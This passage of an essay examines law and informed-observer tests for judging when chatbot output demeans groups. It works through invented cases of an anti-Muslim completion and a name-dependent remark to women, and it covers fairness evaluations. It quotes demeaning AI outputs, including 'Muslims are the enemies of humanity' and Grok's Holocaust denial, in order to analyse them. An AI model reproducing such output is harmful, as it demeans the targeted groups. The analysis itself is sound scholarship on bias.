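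German courts have differed on how slight a verbal disadvantage can be and still count as discrimination. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a bank did not disadvantage a woman by using the masculine word for "customer" on its forms. In 2021 a court in Frankfurt ruled that the national railway did discriminate against non-binary customers by making them choose between "Mr" and "Ms". HIDDEN resembles the railway case in that the system distinguishes between the sexes, which the bank's form did not. But the railway made customers deny who they were. The chatbot's comment was only unhelpful, and a court might well consider that too slight. She would have a much stronger case if the university's own figures showed that the remark reduced women's applications.

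### Which company would pay

Under current EU law, the deployer is normally liable. Hacker and colleagues compare this to an employer's liability for its staff. A university that puts a chatbot on its admissions page could not avoid liability by blaming the company that trained the model.

Some argue that the developer should be liable as well as the deployer, because biased training data or poor feedback often causes the problem and the deployer can do little about either. The person harmed could then sue either one for the full amount, and whichever paid could recover a share from the other. This would give both a reason to test the system. The rule might be harsh on a small charity that uses a large company's model, since a claimant could choose to sue the charity. The charity may then find it difficult to recover money from a much richer developer, particularly if the developer's contract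 limits what it owes.

Other EU laws add little protection. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so it does not cover an insult to a whole religion. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content once they learn of it, but other laws determine what is illegal. *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025) notes that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has some provisions on discriminatory uses. Hacker and colleagues find that the Act's rules on biased training data apply only to systems for high-risk purposes such as hiring. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not explicitly require them to prevent demeaning output.

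Hacker and colleagues therefore want to extend the law to some harms that involve neither a lost opportunity nor open hostility. Their model is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that racially segregated schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good. Segregation gave black children a feeling of inferiority, and the court counted that as an injury. Hacker and colleagues stress that they are not equating AI output with segregation, and they accept that the law cannot punish every slight misrepresentation. Legislators would therefore still have to decide whether a remark like the one in HIDDEN is serious enough.

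### The gap in US law

Although *Brown* recognised this kind of injury, current US law gives people little protection against demeaning text from AI. Xiang explains that federal discrimination law covers particular areas, such as employment, credit, housing and access to public places, and deals mainly with decisions that affect people's lives in them. People generally cannot sue over a representational harm unless it leads to an allocative one.

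Suppose managers use a language model to write performance reviews, and it tends to call women "good team players" and men "strong leaders". If fewer women are promoted as a result, they may have a claim against their employer. The wording alone does not give them a claim. Workplace harassment may be an exception. Hacker and colleagues say US law defines harassment in similar terms to EU law, so an employee whose company's chatbot kept insulting her religion might be able to sue.

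Xiang describes two further obstacles. The first is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. It is unclear whether the law also covers text generated by a company's own model, and some senators have proposed making clear that it does not. The second is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Legal scholars generally agree that it rules out laws against hate speech, and some argue that it also protects AI output, either as the developer's speech or because users have a right to receive it. If they are right, a law against milder demeaning text would almost certainly fail.

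Companies can still filter insults voluntarily. Xiang suggests requiring developers to assess their models for representational harms, so that the threat of bad publicity might partly replace the threat of a lawsuit. Such assessments would probably be more effective against OPEN than HIDDEN, unless they compared replies to different users.

### Legal changes since 2025

The EU has abandoned the AI Liability Directive, the proposal that came closest to filling the gap in EU law. It would have helped people claim compensation for harm caused by AI, and it mentioned violations of dignity and equality. Hacker and colleagues doubted that it would help much with demeaning text, partly because claimants would still have faced a heavy burden of proof. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later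 that year.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, but covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury and the loss of property or data. Under its preamble, discrimination alone should not trigger liability. A user might have a claim if a chatbot's insults made them medically ill, but would not have one if the insults only demeaned them.

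Criminal law can apply where the text is public. In November 2025 prosecutors in Paris widened an investigation of the social network X to include Holocaust denial by its built-in chatbot, Grok, which had posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the posts were public, so the difficulty of applying the law to private chats did not arise.

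In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Most legal analysis of biased software had relied on those rules. Private lawsuits continue, and one has weakened the assumption that only deployers are liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company that makes software for screening candidates. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers who used it, and in May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of other applicants. But the case is about lost jobs, so it does not help people whom a chatbot has only insulted.

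A mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son, who had talked extensively with the company's chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept, at that early stage, that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

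## What an informed observer is asked to judge

Anyone who applies harassment law, or who thinks public meaning can demean people, needs someone to decide what a text conveys. The author's intent can't settle this for a chatbot's insult, because there may have been no intent. The target's feelings can't settle it by themselves either, because people can shrug off a vile insult or be distressed by harmless advice.

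A speaker's intent and the listener's first reaction can both be misleading in the same case. In *The Id, the Ego, and Equal Protection* (1987), the legal scholar Charles Lawrence, who is black, recalls a fellow student telling him, "I don't think of you as a Negro." The student meant it kindly, and Lawrence accepted the compliment, though with a knot in his stomach. He understood only later that the remark assumed that to be thought of as black was to be thought of as less than human.

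The usual solution is to bring in a third reader, an *informed observer*, who knows the relevant context and history and decides what the text expresses. The observer needs this knowledge because the meaning of words and acts is rarely clear without context. Anderson and Pildes give the example of a man who burns a piece of paper. An onlooker can recognize this as a protest after learning that the paper is a draft card and that others are burning theirs at an anti-war rally. But courts and scholars who use such an observer disagree about how much the observer knows, whose standpoint to take and how bad a text has to be.

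### Lawrence's cultural meaning test

Lawrence opposed the rule in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court held that people challenging a law that doesn't mention race must prove that officials meant to discriminate. He objected that racism influences many decisions without anyone noticing, because people absorb it as children and later repress what they know to be wrong. He wanted judges to look at an act's "cultural meaning" instead. A judge would study the act's history and setting, much as an anthropologist might, and ask whether a significant part of the population thinks of it in racial terms.

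Lawrence's clearest example is a barrier that Memphis put up between a white and a black neighbourhood, supposedly because of traffic. He suggests telling people in Memphis the story without mentioning race, then asking them to guess who lived on the excluded side. He thinks few would guess wrong in a city that had labelled its toilets "white" and "colored" only twenty years earlier. A rise in bus fares is different because, although it may cost black residents more on average, fares have no history of being used to mark them as inferior.

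The scholar Larry Simon had argued that nobody can call a remark insulting without judging the speaker's attitude, which is why criticism from a friend differs from the same words from an enemy. Lawrence replied that stigma depends on how an observing public would understand the words, so kindly meant criticism can stigmatise someone if onlookers take it as derogatory, and an intended insult does not if everybody takes it as harmless.

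Under Lawrence's test, a judge who finds that an act has a racial meaning presumes that unconscious attitudes influenced the officials, and so examines their reasons more strictly. The racial meaning alone doesn't make the act unlawful. The presumption makes sense for a city council whose members grew up in the culture, but much less for a sentence that nobody at a software company chose. Only a version of the test without the presumption suits text from a language model, and Lawrence notes that people who regard stigma itself as the injury could use the test that way.

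### How much does the observer know?

For decades the US Supreme Court used a similar observer in cases about religion. The Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed in 1984 that the government breaks this rule if a reasonable observer would think it was endorsing one. In her view, a government that endorses a religion tells people of other beliefs that they are "outsiders, not full members of the political community", which is close to demeaning them.

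In *Capitol Square Review and Advisory Board v. Pinette* (1995), the judges disagreed about what this observer knows. Officials in Columbus, Ohio, had allowed a Christmas tree and a menorah in the square outside the state capitol but refused to let the Ku Klux Klan put up a cross. The Klan won by seven votes to two, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

O'Connor, in one of several opinions the U.S. Supreme Court published in the case, compared the observer to the "reasonable person" of accident law, an ideal rather than an actual person. Her observer knows that all sorts of private groups have used the square and reads the sign disclaiming the state's support, so would not think that Ohio endorsed the cross.

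Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought O'Connor's observer was a "well-schooled jurist". A motorist driving past would see a cross in front of the capitol and might never notice the sign. Stevens thought it was enough that some reasonable observers would see an endorsement, and he gave special weight to people who do not share the faith. O'Connor objected that someone might always reasonably see an endorsement. Stevens answered that requiring reasonableness still excludes silly readings, such as taking an exotic cow at the zoo for official approval of Hinduism.

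Chatbots often carry a small notice saying that AI can make mistakes. O'Connor's observer would read it and know that no employee wrote the reply, while Stevens's would see an insult on a famous company's page. But the notice is relevant only to whose message the text is. It does not make the text less insulting, just as the Klan's sign did not change the cross it accompanied.

Stevens also remarked that people don't take an advertisement for the opinion of the billboard's owner, but they can infer that he isn't deeply opposed to it, because he could have refused it. A company that can filter its chatbot's replies is in much the same position, at least for insults that a reasonable filter would have caught.

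In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Bremerton School Dist.* (2022), the majority said that the court had "long ago abandoned" the endorsement test and that judges should look to history instead. A school district had suspended a football coach who prayed on the field after games, partly because it feared a reasonable observer would think it endorsed his prayers. The majority complained that the test had led courts to different results in materially identical cases and encouraged governments to suppress private religious speech because of somebody's mistaken impression. The worry about suppression matters less when a company judges its own chatbot's replies, but the complaint about inconsistent results could apply to any test that uses an informed observer.

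### Why Canada separates hatred from belittling

Canadian courts still use a reasonable-person test, but only to identify extreme speech. In 2001 and 2002, William Whatcott distributed flyers against homosexuality in two Saskatchewan cities, and four people who received them at home complained. The province prohibited publications that exposed people to hatred because of traits such as sexual orientation. It also prohibited any publication that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity" of people for the same reasons. In *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada kept the ban on exposing people to hatred and struck out the words about ridicule, belittling and dignity.

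The test is objective: a court asks whether a reasonable person who knew the context would think the text likely to expose people to "detestation and vilification". It does not depend on how strongly the author felt, according to a passage quoted by the media law blog Inforrm (2013). The law also did not require intent or proof of harm. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted this because unintended discrimination is more widespread than deliberate discrimination, and because it is hard to prove what a particular text caused.

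The court separated hatred from belittling because the law was meant to reduce discrimination against vulnerable groups, and it saw no rational connection between that aim and a ban on text that merely ridicules or belittles. Such a ban would also restrict far more speech than necessary. These are reasons to limit what a state may punish, but they do not show that belittling text is harmless or demeans no one. A developer deciding what its own chatbot should say punishes nobody, so it has little reason to allow everything short of hatred.

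Two of the flyers met the test because they portrayed gay people as a menace, cited respected sources to make sweeping claims look credible and called for discrimination. The court considered the other two, which reproduced a page of classified advertisements with handwritten comments, offensive but not hateful.

The court made the test stricter in *Ward* (2021), by five votes to four. Mike Ward, a comedian, had mocked Jérémy Gabriel, a young singer with a disability that affects his face and hearing. The majority asked whether a reasonable person would think the jokes incited others to vilify Gabriel, or to detest his humanity, on a prohibited ground such as disability. That person would also have to think the jokes were likely to lead to discriminatory treatment of Gabriel. The majority ruled for Ward. The dissenters saw no good reason to tolerate words that humiliate a disabled child when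 nobody would tolerate conduct with the same effect.

### Combining the target's view with reasonableness

British law gives the target a larger role. The Equality Act 2010 defines harassment much as EU law does, except that either a violation of dignity or a hostile environment is enough. When a claim rests on the conduct's effect, section 26(4) requires a tribunal to consider the target's perception, the other circumstances and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. The Court of Appeal explained in *Pemberton v Inwood* (2018) that a claim based on effect fails if the target did not perceive that effect or if the reaction was unreasonable.

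The threshold can be much lower than Canada's. In *Richmond Pharmacology v Dhaliwal* (2009), decided under an earlier law with similar wording, a manager told a departing employee of Indian origin that they would probably meet again unless she was "married off in India". The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding of harassment over that one remark. But it warned against encouraging hypersensitivity and said a remark may count for less if the speaker evidently meant no offence. Intention is therefore still relevant as part of the context, although it doesn't decide the case.

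This approach suits someone seeking compensation for an insult she has read. It is less suited to testing a chatbot before release, when there is no target yet and testers would have to imagine one.

| Test | What the observer knows | Whose standpoint | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | The act's history and social setting | The predominant culture, as a judge interprets it | A significant part of the population gives the act a racial meaning |
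| Endorsement test, O'Connor's version | The place's history and any disclaimer | An ideal member of the community | This observer would see an endorsement |
| Endorsement test, Stevens's version | What ordinary viewers know | Reasonable viewers, especially those of other beliefs | Some of them would be likely to see an endorsement |
| *Whatcott* | The context and circumstances | A reasonable person | The text is likely to expose people to detestation and vilification |
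| *Ward* | The context and circumstances | A reasonable person | The text incites others to vilify people or detest their humanity, and is likely to lead to discrimination |
| Equality Act, section 26(4) | All the circumstances of the case | The target's, which a tribunal checks for reasonableness | The conduct violates dignity or creates a hostile environment |

### Questions to ask about a generated text

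None of these tests was designed for language models, but together they suggest what someone assessing a reply should ask:

1. What do the words say when one reads the whole reply?
2. What have people said about this group in the past, and what did they use it to justify?
3. Who receives the reply, and do they belong to the group?
4. Where does the reply appear, and what instructions or notices come with it?
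5. What would a neutral reply to the same request have said?
6. Whose text will readers take it to be, and what standing does that person or organisation have?

The courts' tests have no close counterpart to the question about a neutral reply, since Whatcott's flyers were unsolicited. A chatbot, however, responds to a request, which may call for ugly material. A student who asks what wartime propaganda claimed about an enemy needs to see some of those claims. Comparing the reply with a neutral one helps separate what the user asked for from what the system added.

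The speaker's standing is the most controversial item, because philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's reply has a speaker. An assessor can leave that question open and ask whom readers will reasonably associate with the text. An assessor who accepts Hellman's power condition will give the answer a lot of weight, but one who follows Reinhardt may ignore it.

### Working through OPEN

Suppose that in OPEN a student uses a large company's writing assistant to begin an essay on world religions. She types "Muslims are", and the assistant adds "the enemies of humanity", words the model Luminous once produced.

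The words describe every member of a religion as a threat to everybody else. They do not criticise a doctrine or report something that particular people did. If the assistant had gone on to say that this was a false slogan used by violent extremists, the passage would have expressed something quite different, but in OPEN the sentence stops there. Presenting a group as a menace was one of the signs of hatred that the Supreme Court of Canada found in Whatcott's flyers.

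Readers should take the sentence seriously because people have used claims like it to justify assaults on Muslims and demands to keep them out of a country. If the assistant had written that stamp collectors were the enemies of humanity, most people would have laughed, because nobody has ever attacked stamp collectors on such grounds. The observer needs to know this history and where the text appears, since a religious group can be a vulnerable minority in one country and the great majority in another.

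The insult will probably hurt a Muslim student more than a non-Muslim one, but the sentence expresses the same contempt in both cases. An observer who had to know the student's religion before deciding would be judging the effect on her.

Nothing in the setting excuses the sentence, because the student is not studying prejudice in a model or writing dialogue for a bigoted character in a novel.

The assistant could easily have completed the student's two words in many other ways. "Muslims are followers of Islam", for example, would have suited an essay on world religions. The request therefore did not call for an insult, though a defender of the company might say that so short a prompt left the assistant to guess.

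Finally, readers will connect the sentence with the company whose name is on the assistant. Even if they don't believe the company's staff agree with the sentence, they may reasonably wonder, as with the billboard, why the company allowed it. A large company also meets Hellman's power condition.

The observer should conclude that the sentence demeans Muslims. The legal results are less clear. A reasonable person in Canada might well see detestation in the words, but Saskatchewan's law concerned published or displayed material, and a private reply may be neither. The passages Inforrm quotes also suggest that a single remark may count for less than repeated attacks. Under *Ward*, it would also matter whether one student's draft was likely to lead to discrimination. In Britain, the Equality Act's ban on harassment by providers of public services does not cover religion, so the student could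 not bring that claim. These obstacles come from the scope and thresholds of the laws and do not make the sentence less insulting.

The thresholds matter more for a milder completion, such as "Muslims are usually too strict to be much fun." This belittles Muslims and relies on a stereotype, but it does not portray them as dangerous or hateful, so it would almost certainly fall below the threshold of the Canadian test. An assessor using the six questions could still find it demeaning, though less seriously so.

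### Is the test too vague?

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the leading opinion in *Pinette*, said that the endorsement test "supplies no standard whatsoever". He pointed out that his colleagues could not agree on whether the observer was anyone at all, an average person or an unusually well-informed one. He thought that even if they settled that, judges would disagree about what this imaginary person would think.

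An assessor can answer the first part of this objection by describing the observer in advance. A company might specify that the observer has read the whole conversation, knows the group's history in the user's country and knows that a machine wrote the reply, but has not seen the company's internal tests. This would remove disputes like the one between O'Connor and Stevens. The description would also be easy to criticise, since anyone could see what knowledge the company had excluded.

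The second part is harder to answer. In Whatcott's case, a tribunal found that all four flyers broke the law, and a judge agreed. An appeal court then found that none did, and the Supreme Court of Canada found that two did. The courts did not apply exactly the same test, but they read the same few pages and disagreed even with a threshold as high as hatred. People who rate chatbots' replies also disagree, so we can't expect an imaginary reader to give a single answer every time.

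Lawrence's examples still show that many cases are easy. Hardly anyone would hesitate to judge the Memphis barrier differently from the bus fare, or OPEN differently from the definition of a Muslim. How much the doubtful cases matter depends on the consequences of the verdict. Vagueness is a serious fault in a law that can make a man pay thousands of dollars for distributing flyers. It is more tolerable in a test that a developer uses to choose which replies to re-examine, because a mistake there usually leads only to some wasted work or an overcautious answer.

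### Whose opinion does the observer hold?

A different worry is that the "reasonable" observer will hold the majority's opinions. This worry applies to Lawrence's test. When subcultures read an act differently, his simplest suggestion is to recognise a racial meaning only if the predominant culture widely shares it. A joke about a minority would then pass the test if most people saw nothing wrong with it.

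Lawrence was not satisfied with this suggestion. In a footnote he observes that people on the receiving end of a culture's attitudes may understand them better than people who are fully at home in that culture, much as a foreign anthropologist can notice what local people take for granted. He thinks judges might therefore give special weight to the affected group's reading in hard cases. Stevens's concern for people who do not share a display's religion has a similar purpose.

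The informed observer must also be able to disagree with the majority. Most people polled at the time would have seen little wrong with the office compliments that Anderson and Pildes describe, but an observer who knew how those offices treated women could have recognised the insult. The observer should base the verdict on such reasons, which a sceptic can check. Surveys can be part of the evidence, but they should not decide the verdict.

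Members of the target group can still be wrong, and they often disagree. Lawrence mentions black students who choose to live in a separate dormitory, which outsiders might see as segregation while the students see it as solidarity. Letting any member's objection settle the matter would also bring back the problem of the easily hurt reader.

The observer's judgment depends on who imagines the observer. Lawrence admits that American judges come mostly from elite white backgrounds and share the blind spots of their class. He replies that every kind of interpretation has this problem, and that his test at least makes judges listen to evidence about their own assumptions. That seems right, but judges can listen to evidence without believing it. The problem is worse inside a company, because the people imagining the observer may also have built the chatbot, and no opposing side calls witnesses.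 Members of the affected groups, and outsiders with no stake in the product, would have to help decide what the observer thinks and be free to publish their disagreements.

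## Where the observer's judgement fails for text shaped by training data

Even a fair and varied panel would have trouble judging a chatbot, because courts devised the informed observer to judge what people do. A person who hands out a flyer or puts up a cross usually has a reason, and everybody can look at the same object. A language model generates millions of different replies from patterns in its training text, and each user sees only a few of them. This causes seven problems for the observer, some of which have better answers than others.

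### Text with no reasons behind it

An observer normally works out what an act expresses by asking why somebody did it. In one of Anderson and Pildes's examples, someone doesn't visit their mother in hospital. Staying away to avoid infecting her shows concern, but staying away because hospitals are unpleasant is callous. The absence looks the same to an onlooker in both cases, so what it expresses depends on what the person treated as a reason for it.

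The remark in HIDDEN is ambiguous in the same way. A human tutor who tells an applicant that the mathematics can feel intimidating might say so because she said she was nervous, or because she is a woman. A model may have neither reason if, as *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* argues, it forms no intentions.

The best reply is that even if models don't have reasons, developers do. They choose the training text, write the instructions for raters and decide which faults to fix before release. For example, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a test that compares replies to users with different names. The company says the test is now a standard evaluation and will inform decisions about releasing future systems. Another company might skip such a test to save money.

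Anderson and Pildes's theory can cover these choices, including failures to act. Teenagers who honk a car horn late at night may only want to call a friend, but they are inconsiderate because they don't treat the neighbours' sleep as a reason to stop. The theory also suggests where to look for an organisation's reasons. One can interpret an American statute without discovering every legislator's private motives, because Congress itself treats certain documents, such as committee reports, as authoritative. A company's instructions to raters, test results and release records could serve the same purpose.

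However, these reasons concern the whole system. They might explain why a company released a chatbot that makes the remark to many women, but not why this applicant received it. The observer can partly explain that by changing the name and checking whether the remark disappears. This test identifies a cause rather than a reason, but that is close to what the applicant would want to know.

### Does a statistical origin excuse a text?

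An informed observer should know that models generate text from statistical patterns. But this knowledge may lead the observer to excuse every insult as a product of those patterns. Without it, an observer may wrongly assume that someone wrote the text out of spite.

Some evidence suggests that people excuse too much. Among the Norwegian technology workers whom Bigman and colleagues surveyed, only the better-informed were more lenient towards an algorithm than towards a human. In another of the team's experiments, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also suggests that people may underreact to discrimination by algorithms, and that such discrimination could help make harmful stereotypes seem normal.

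Even people directly affected by an AI system's output may judge it leniently. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that participants who received unfavourable decisions thought them fairer, and reacted less negatively, when the decisions came from AI. However, those decisions were not necessarily discriminatory, and Surdel and colleagues found that people saw more sexism in algorithms than in humans. *When AI is sexist* (Akay, Kanero and Bagci, 2026) describes people's responses to discrimination by AI as still largely unknown.

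The observer can avoid the dilemma by judging the text and the blame separately. How a sentence came about affects who is to blame for it, but a reader can understand "the enemies of humanity" without knowing its origin.

Understanding the mechanism can also make a case look worse. In 2015 a paediatrician in Cambridge could not get into the women's changing room at her gym because its software treated everyone with the title "Dr" as a man. This means that the staff did not intend to insult her, but also that the software would lock out every other woman who joined with the title "Dr". Similarly, an observer who learns that a reply has a statistical origin should ask who else is getting replies like it.

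### Working through HIDDEN

Suppose the woman in HIDDEN is called Emily and the man James, and the observer sees only Emily's reply. The advice is sound, and the one doubtful sentence says the mathematics "can feel intimidating". An observer who knows how often people have discouraged girls from mathematics may be slightly suspicious. But many guides to engineering degrees offer such reassurance to everyone, so a neutral reply might well include it. The reply appears on the university's own page, so readers will take it as the university's advice. So far the observer has no good reason to object to what seems a kind sentence from an institution that wants applicants.

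The observer then reads James's reply, which is the same but lacks the reassurance. The name could explain the difference, but so could chance, since the system might have added the sentence for James on another day.

The university therefore runs the request 1,000 times with women's names and 1,000 times with men's names. Suppose the remark appears in 620 of the replies to women and 90 of the replies to men. That difference is too large to be chance, so the observer now knows that when the system reassures a woman, it is usually because of her name, when nothing else about her suggests she needs it. Together, the replies mildly demean women by presenting them as likely to find the subject hard to face.

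It is less clear whether the reply Emily received demeans her. If about 90 of the 620 women would have received the remark even with a man's name, the other 530 received it because of their sex. Nobody can tell which group Emily belongs to. One could say that each of the 530 was demeaned but cannot know it, or that the pattern demeans women as a group and no single reply does. The second description seems better, because the evidence is about the pattern. But it gives Emily a weaker complaint than she would have against a tutor who looked at her name and decided to reassure her.

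The pattern is also hard to fit into the idea of public meaning. Anderson and Pildes require that people could recognise a meaning by reflecting on it, but applicants who each have one reply could not discover this pattern by reflection. They would need the other replies, which only the university and its supplier hold. The meaning is public only in the sense that any competent reader would see it after comparing the replies.

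Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, discuss a real user's request to "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. When the researchers told ChatGPT that the user was called Anthony, it suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time. For Ashley, it did so only about half the time. Many of the people who rated the replies thought that giving a woman the education projects and a man the engineering ones reflected a harmful stereotype. Yet a list of classroom activities is a reasonable answer, and neither list contains an offensive word. OpenAI says that individual users are unlikely to notice such differences.

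*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes instance harms, such as slurs, which can be identified from a single output, from distributional harms, which appear only across many outputs. For example, a model that nearly always makes doctors male causes a distributional harm, even though the sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own. An observer who reads one reply at a time can find only instance harms.

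### A rare accident or a stable tendency?

In 2026 researchers reported that ChatGPT could become abusive in heated exchanges. When a human threatened violence over a parking dispute, ChatGPT's reply included "real tough guy aren't you?" (Euronews, 2026). The insult did not target anyone's group, and the researchers found the chatbot less impolite than people were. But the reply alone doesn't show whether the system usually answers threats with sarcasm or did so once in a thousand attempts.

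The obvious remedy is to run the same request many times, but this isn't always possible. OpenAI told Euronews that the conversations involved GPT-4o, a model it no longer offers. The observer also has to decide what counts as the same situation, because the sarcasm may be very rare across all conversations but quite common after a threat. A company that wants to call an insult an anomaly can usually do so by counting it against a large enough set of conversations.

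Frequency matters differently in the two invented cases. In OPEN, the sentence calling Muslims the enemies of humanity is demeaning whether the system generates it daily or once a decade. The rate is relevant to how much harm the system does and how careless the company was. In HIDDEN, the replies are demeaning only if the chatbot suggests engineering and education projects at different rates to Anthony and Ashley. If it gave each of them both kinds of project equally often, a quarter of random pairs of replies would still give him engineering and her education, and another quarter would show the reverse. Someone could post only the first kind of pair online as convincing evidence of a bias that did not exist.

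### Generalisations that match the statistics

An observer who excuses a reply as statistically accurate should have to produce the figures, because associations in text only partly follow the facts. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, two legal scholars, cite research in which the gender associations of occupations in text had a correlation of 0.50 with real differences in employment, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Some associations are wrong. One image generator linked "social services" with people who were not white, although most Americans who received food stamps were white.

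A guess based on accurate figures may still be demeaning. Anderson and Pildes imagine a white hotel guest who hands his car keys to the first black man he meets at the entrance, taking him for a valet despite his business suit and briefcase. If nine out of ten black men at that entrance were valets, the guess would be more likely to be right. But the guest would still have ignored the suit and briefcase and inferred the man's job from his skin colour, and hearing the percentage is unlikely to make the man feel better.

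Eidelson's account of respect for autonomy helps to explain this. He thinks treating people as individuals includes giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. One can still use statistics, as long as they don't crowd out better evidence. If Emily's request mentioned that she had won a mathematics competition, a remark about mathematics being intimidating would ignore the most relevant thing in it.

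Even without such evidence, her sex is a poor guide to whether she needs reassurance. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men who apply for engineering worry about the mathematics. A chatbot that reassures only women will reassure 40% of them unnecessarily and miss the 40% of men who are worried. It would do better to ask applicants whether they are worried.

Some generalisations about groups are acceptable. A medical chatbot might tell a woman that a heart attack can cause nausea as well as chest pain, because women more often have that symptom. The reply uses a statistical difference to help her and doesn't lower her standing. A student who asks what share of engineers are women should get the figure. The observer therefore has to consider how the reply uses a generalisation, as well as whether it is true.

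### An observer from the same culture

The observer's standards may come from the culture that produced the training text. Someone who grew up hearing that girls find mathematics frightening may read the remark to Emily as ordinary kindness, and a model trained on that culture's writing is likely to produce the remark.

Looking at a machine's output may help people notice biases they have absorbed. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) reports that participants saw more of their own biases in an algorithm's decisions than in themselves, and were more willing to correct decisions they thought an algorithm had made. But this helps only with biases that people can recognise as biases when they see them.

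*Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) treats the shared culture as an advantage. Courts often need to know what most people mean by a word or expect of each other. They usually rely on dictionaries, surveys and expert witnesses, which may be out of date, unrepresentative or inconclusive. Models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data, so the paper proposes using those patterns as additional evidence.

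In an earlier experiment, they and their colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures, each showing either two or ten circles. The generator learned to produce other numbers of circles too, but still strongly favoured two and ten. An American judge, Kevin Newsom, has already tried something like their proposal. In a 2024 insurance case, he asked ChatGPT and other chatbots to help decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping".

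Hacohen and Elkin-Koren apply the idea mainly to contracts and copyright, but it could also help with one part of the observer's task, judging whether a remark draws on a familiar stereotype. An assessor could give several models the remark about intimidating mathematics and ask each to guess the recipient's sex, much as Lawrence wanted to ask people in Memphis to say who lived behind the traffic barrier. If nearly all of the models guessed that the recipient was a woman, that would be evidence that the remark draws on one.

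Hacohen and Elkin-Koren discuss several reasons the evidence could be poor. Post-training changes a model's patterns in ways that outsiders cannot trace, and rewording a question can change the answer completely. Most of the training text is in English, and much of it is old. Writers also leave out what everybody takes for granted. One program that gathered facts from text found about 625 times as many mentions of people having eyes as of people having a spleen. A stereotype so familiar that nobody states it might be just as hard to detect.

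Hacohen and Elkin-Koren want litigants to disclose their models and prompts so that the other side can challenge the method. A company that tests its own chatbot has no opposing party to challenge its method unless it invites someone to do so.

They also warn against confusing what is with what ought to be, a distinction that limits how far one model can judge another. A model's guess about Emily's sex may show that a stereotype is common, but not that using it is acceptable. Most office writing from the years when men routinely complimented female colleagues on their looks probably treated the habit as good manners. A judge model trained only on that writing would probably approve of it too. Post-training could correct this, but the model would then be applying the standards of the developer and its raters. If two models learned from much the same web pages, their agreement is weak evidence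 that they are right.

Model judges can also be too strict. Eloundou and colleagues at first told their model judge which reply had gone to which group, and it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same label even when they swapped which group had received which reply. Hiding the groups from the judge reduced the problem. It seems sensible to use model judges to flag replies for review, and to leave the final decision to people, including members of the group concerned.

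### Readers with conflicting conventions

Courts apply their tests within one society, but a company may offer the same chatbot in a hundred countries. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that discrimination can follow social hierarchies specific to a culture or locality. Suppose a chatbot congratulates an Indian student on her place at medical college and, going only by her surname, adds that the reserved places must have helped. An American rater might see a harmless comment about admissions, but many Indian readers would recognise a common slight against Dalits. India reserves places for Dalits, among other groups, and they often hear that they have not earned their places.

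People in the same country can disagree about whether a word is demeaning, too. "Queer" was an insult for decades. Many people now use it proudly about themselves, while others, often older, still hear the insult. A reclaimed slur can be friendly between members of the group but hostile from an outsider. A chatbot belongs to no group, so it cannot use the word as an insider would. But if it avoids the word when a user has just called himself queer, it may seem to treat his name for himself as dirty.

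The most practical answer is to judge a text by the conventions of the people it is for, and to say whose conventions those are. The user's language, country and own words often show which conventions apply. If a user describes his own identity with a particular word, a chatbot can use that word for him without applying it to strangers. A company that chooses to do business in India can't plead ignorance of local conventions as a tourist might. In Anderson and Pildes's view, even a foreigner who doesn't know that he should shake someone's hand can express disrespect by not doing so.

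This answer works less well when many audiences read the same text, such as a summary above search results. Sometimes a different wording will suit everyone. When none does, following the larger audience would let the majority decide what demeans a minority. Giving every objector a veto would sometimes let one group decide what another may call itself. The observer can describe this conflict accurately but has no neutral way to resolve it.

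### A revised test

An observer who judges text from a language model needs more material than any single reader has:

1. the reply, with the whole conversation and the place where it appeared
2. a large sample of other replies to the same request
3. replies to requests that differ only in a sign of the user's group
4. the developer's choices about training text, raters' instructions, testing and release, with its reasons for them
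5. the views of people from the affected groups in the places where the company offers the system

The observer should then judge the sentence, the pattern and the company's choices separately, because a single verdict would hide the differences between the cases.

| Case | The sentence | The pattern | The company's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | Demeans Muslims | Shows how often this happens and whether other religions get similar insults | Careless if the company skipped obvious tests |
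| HIDDEN, if the remark depends on the name | Seems kind when read alone | Mildly demeans women | Worse if the company knew and did nothing |
| HIDDEN, if men get the remark as often | Seems kind | Nothing demeaning | Nothing to answer for |

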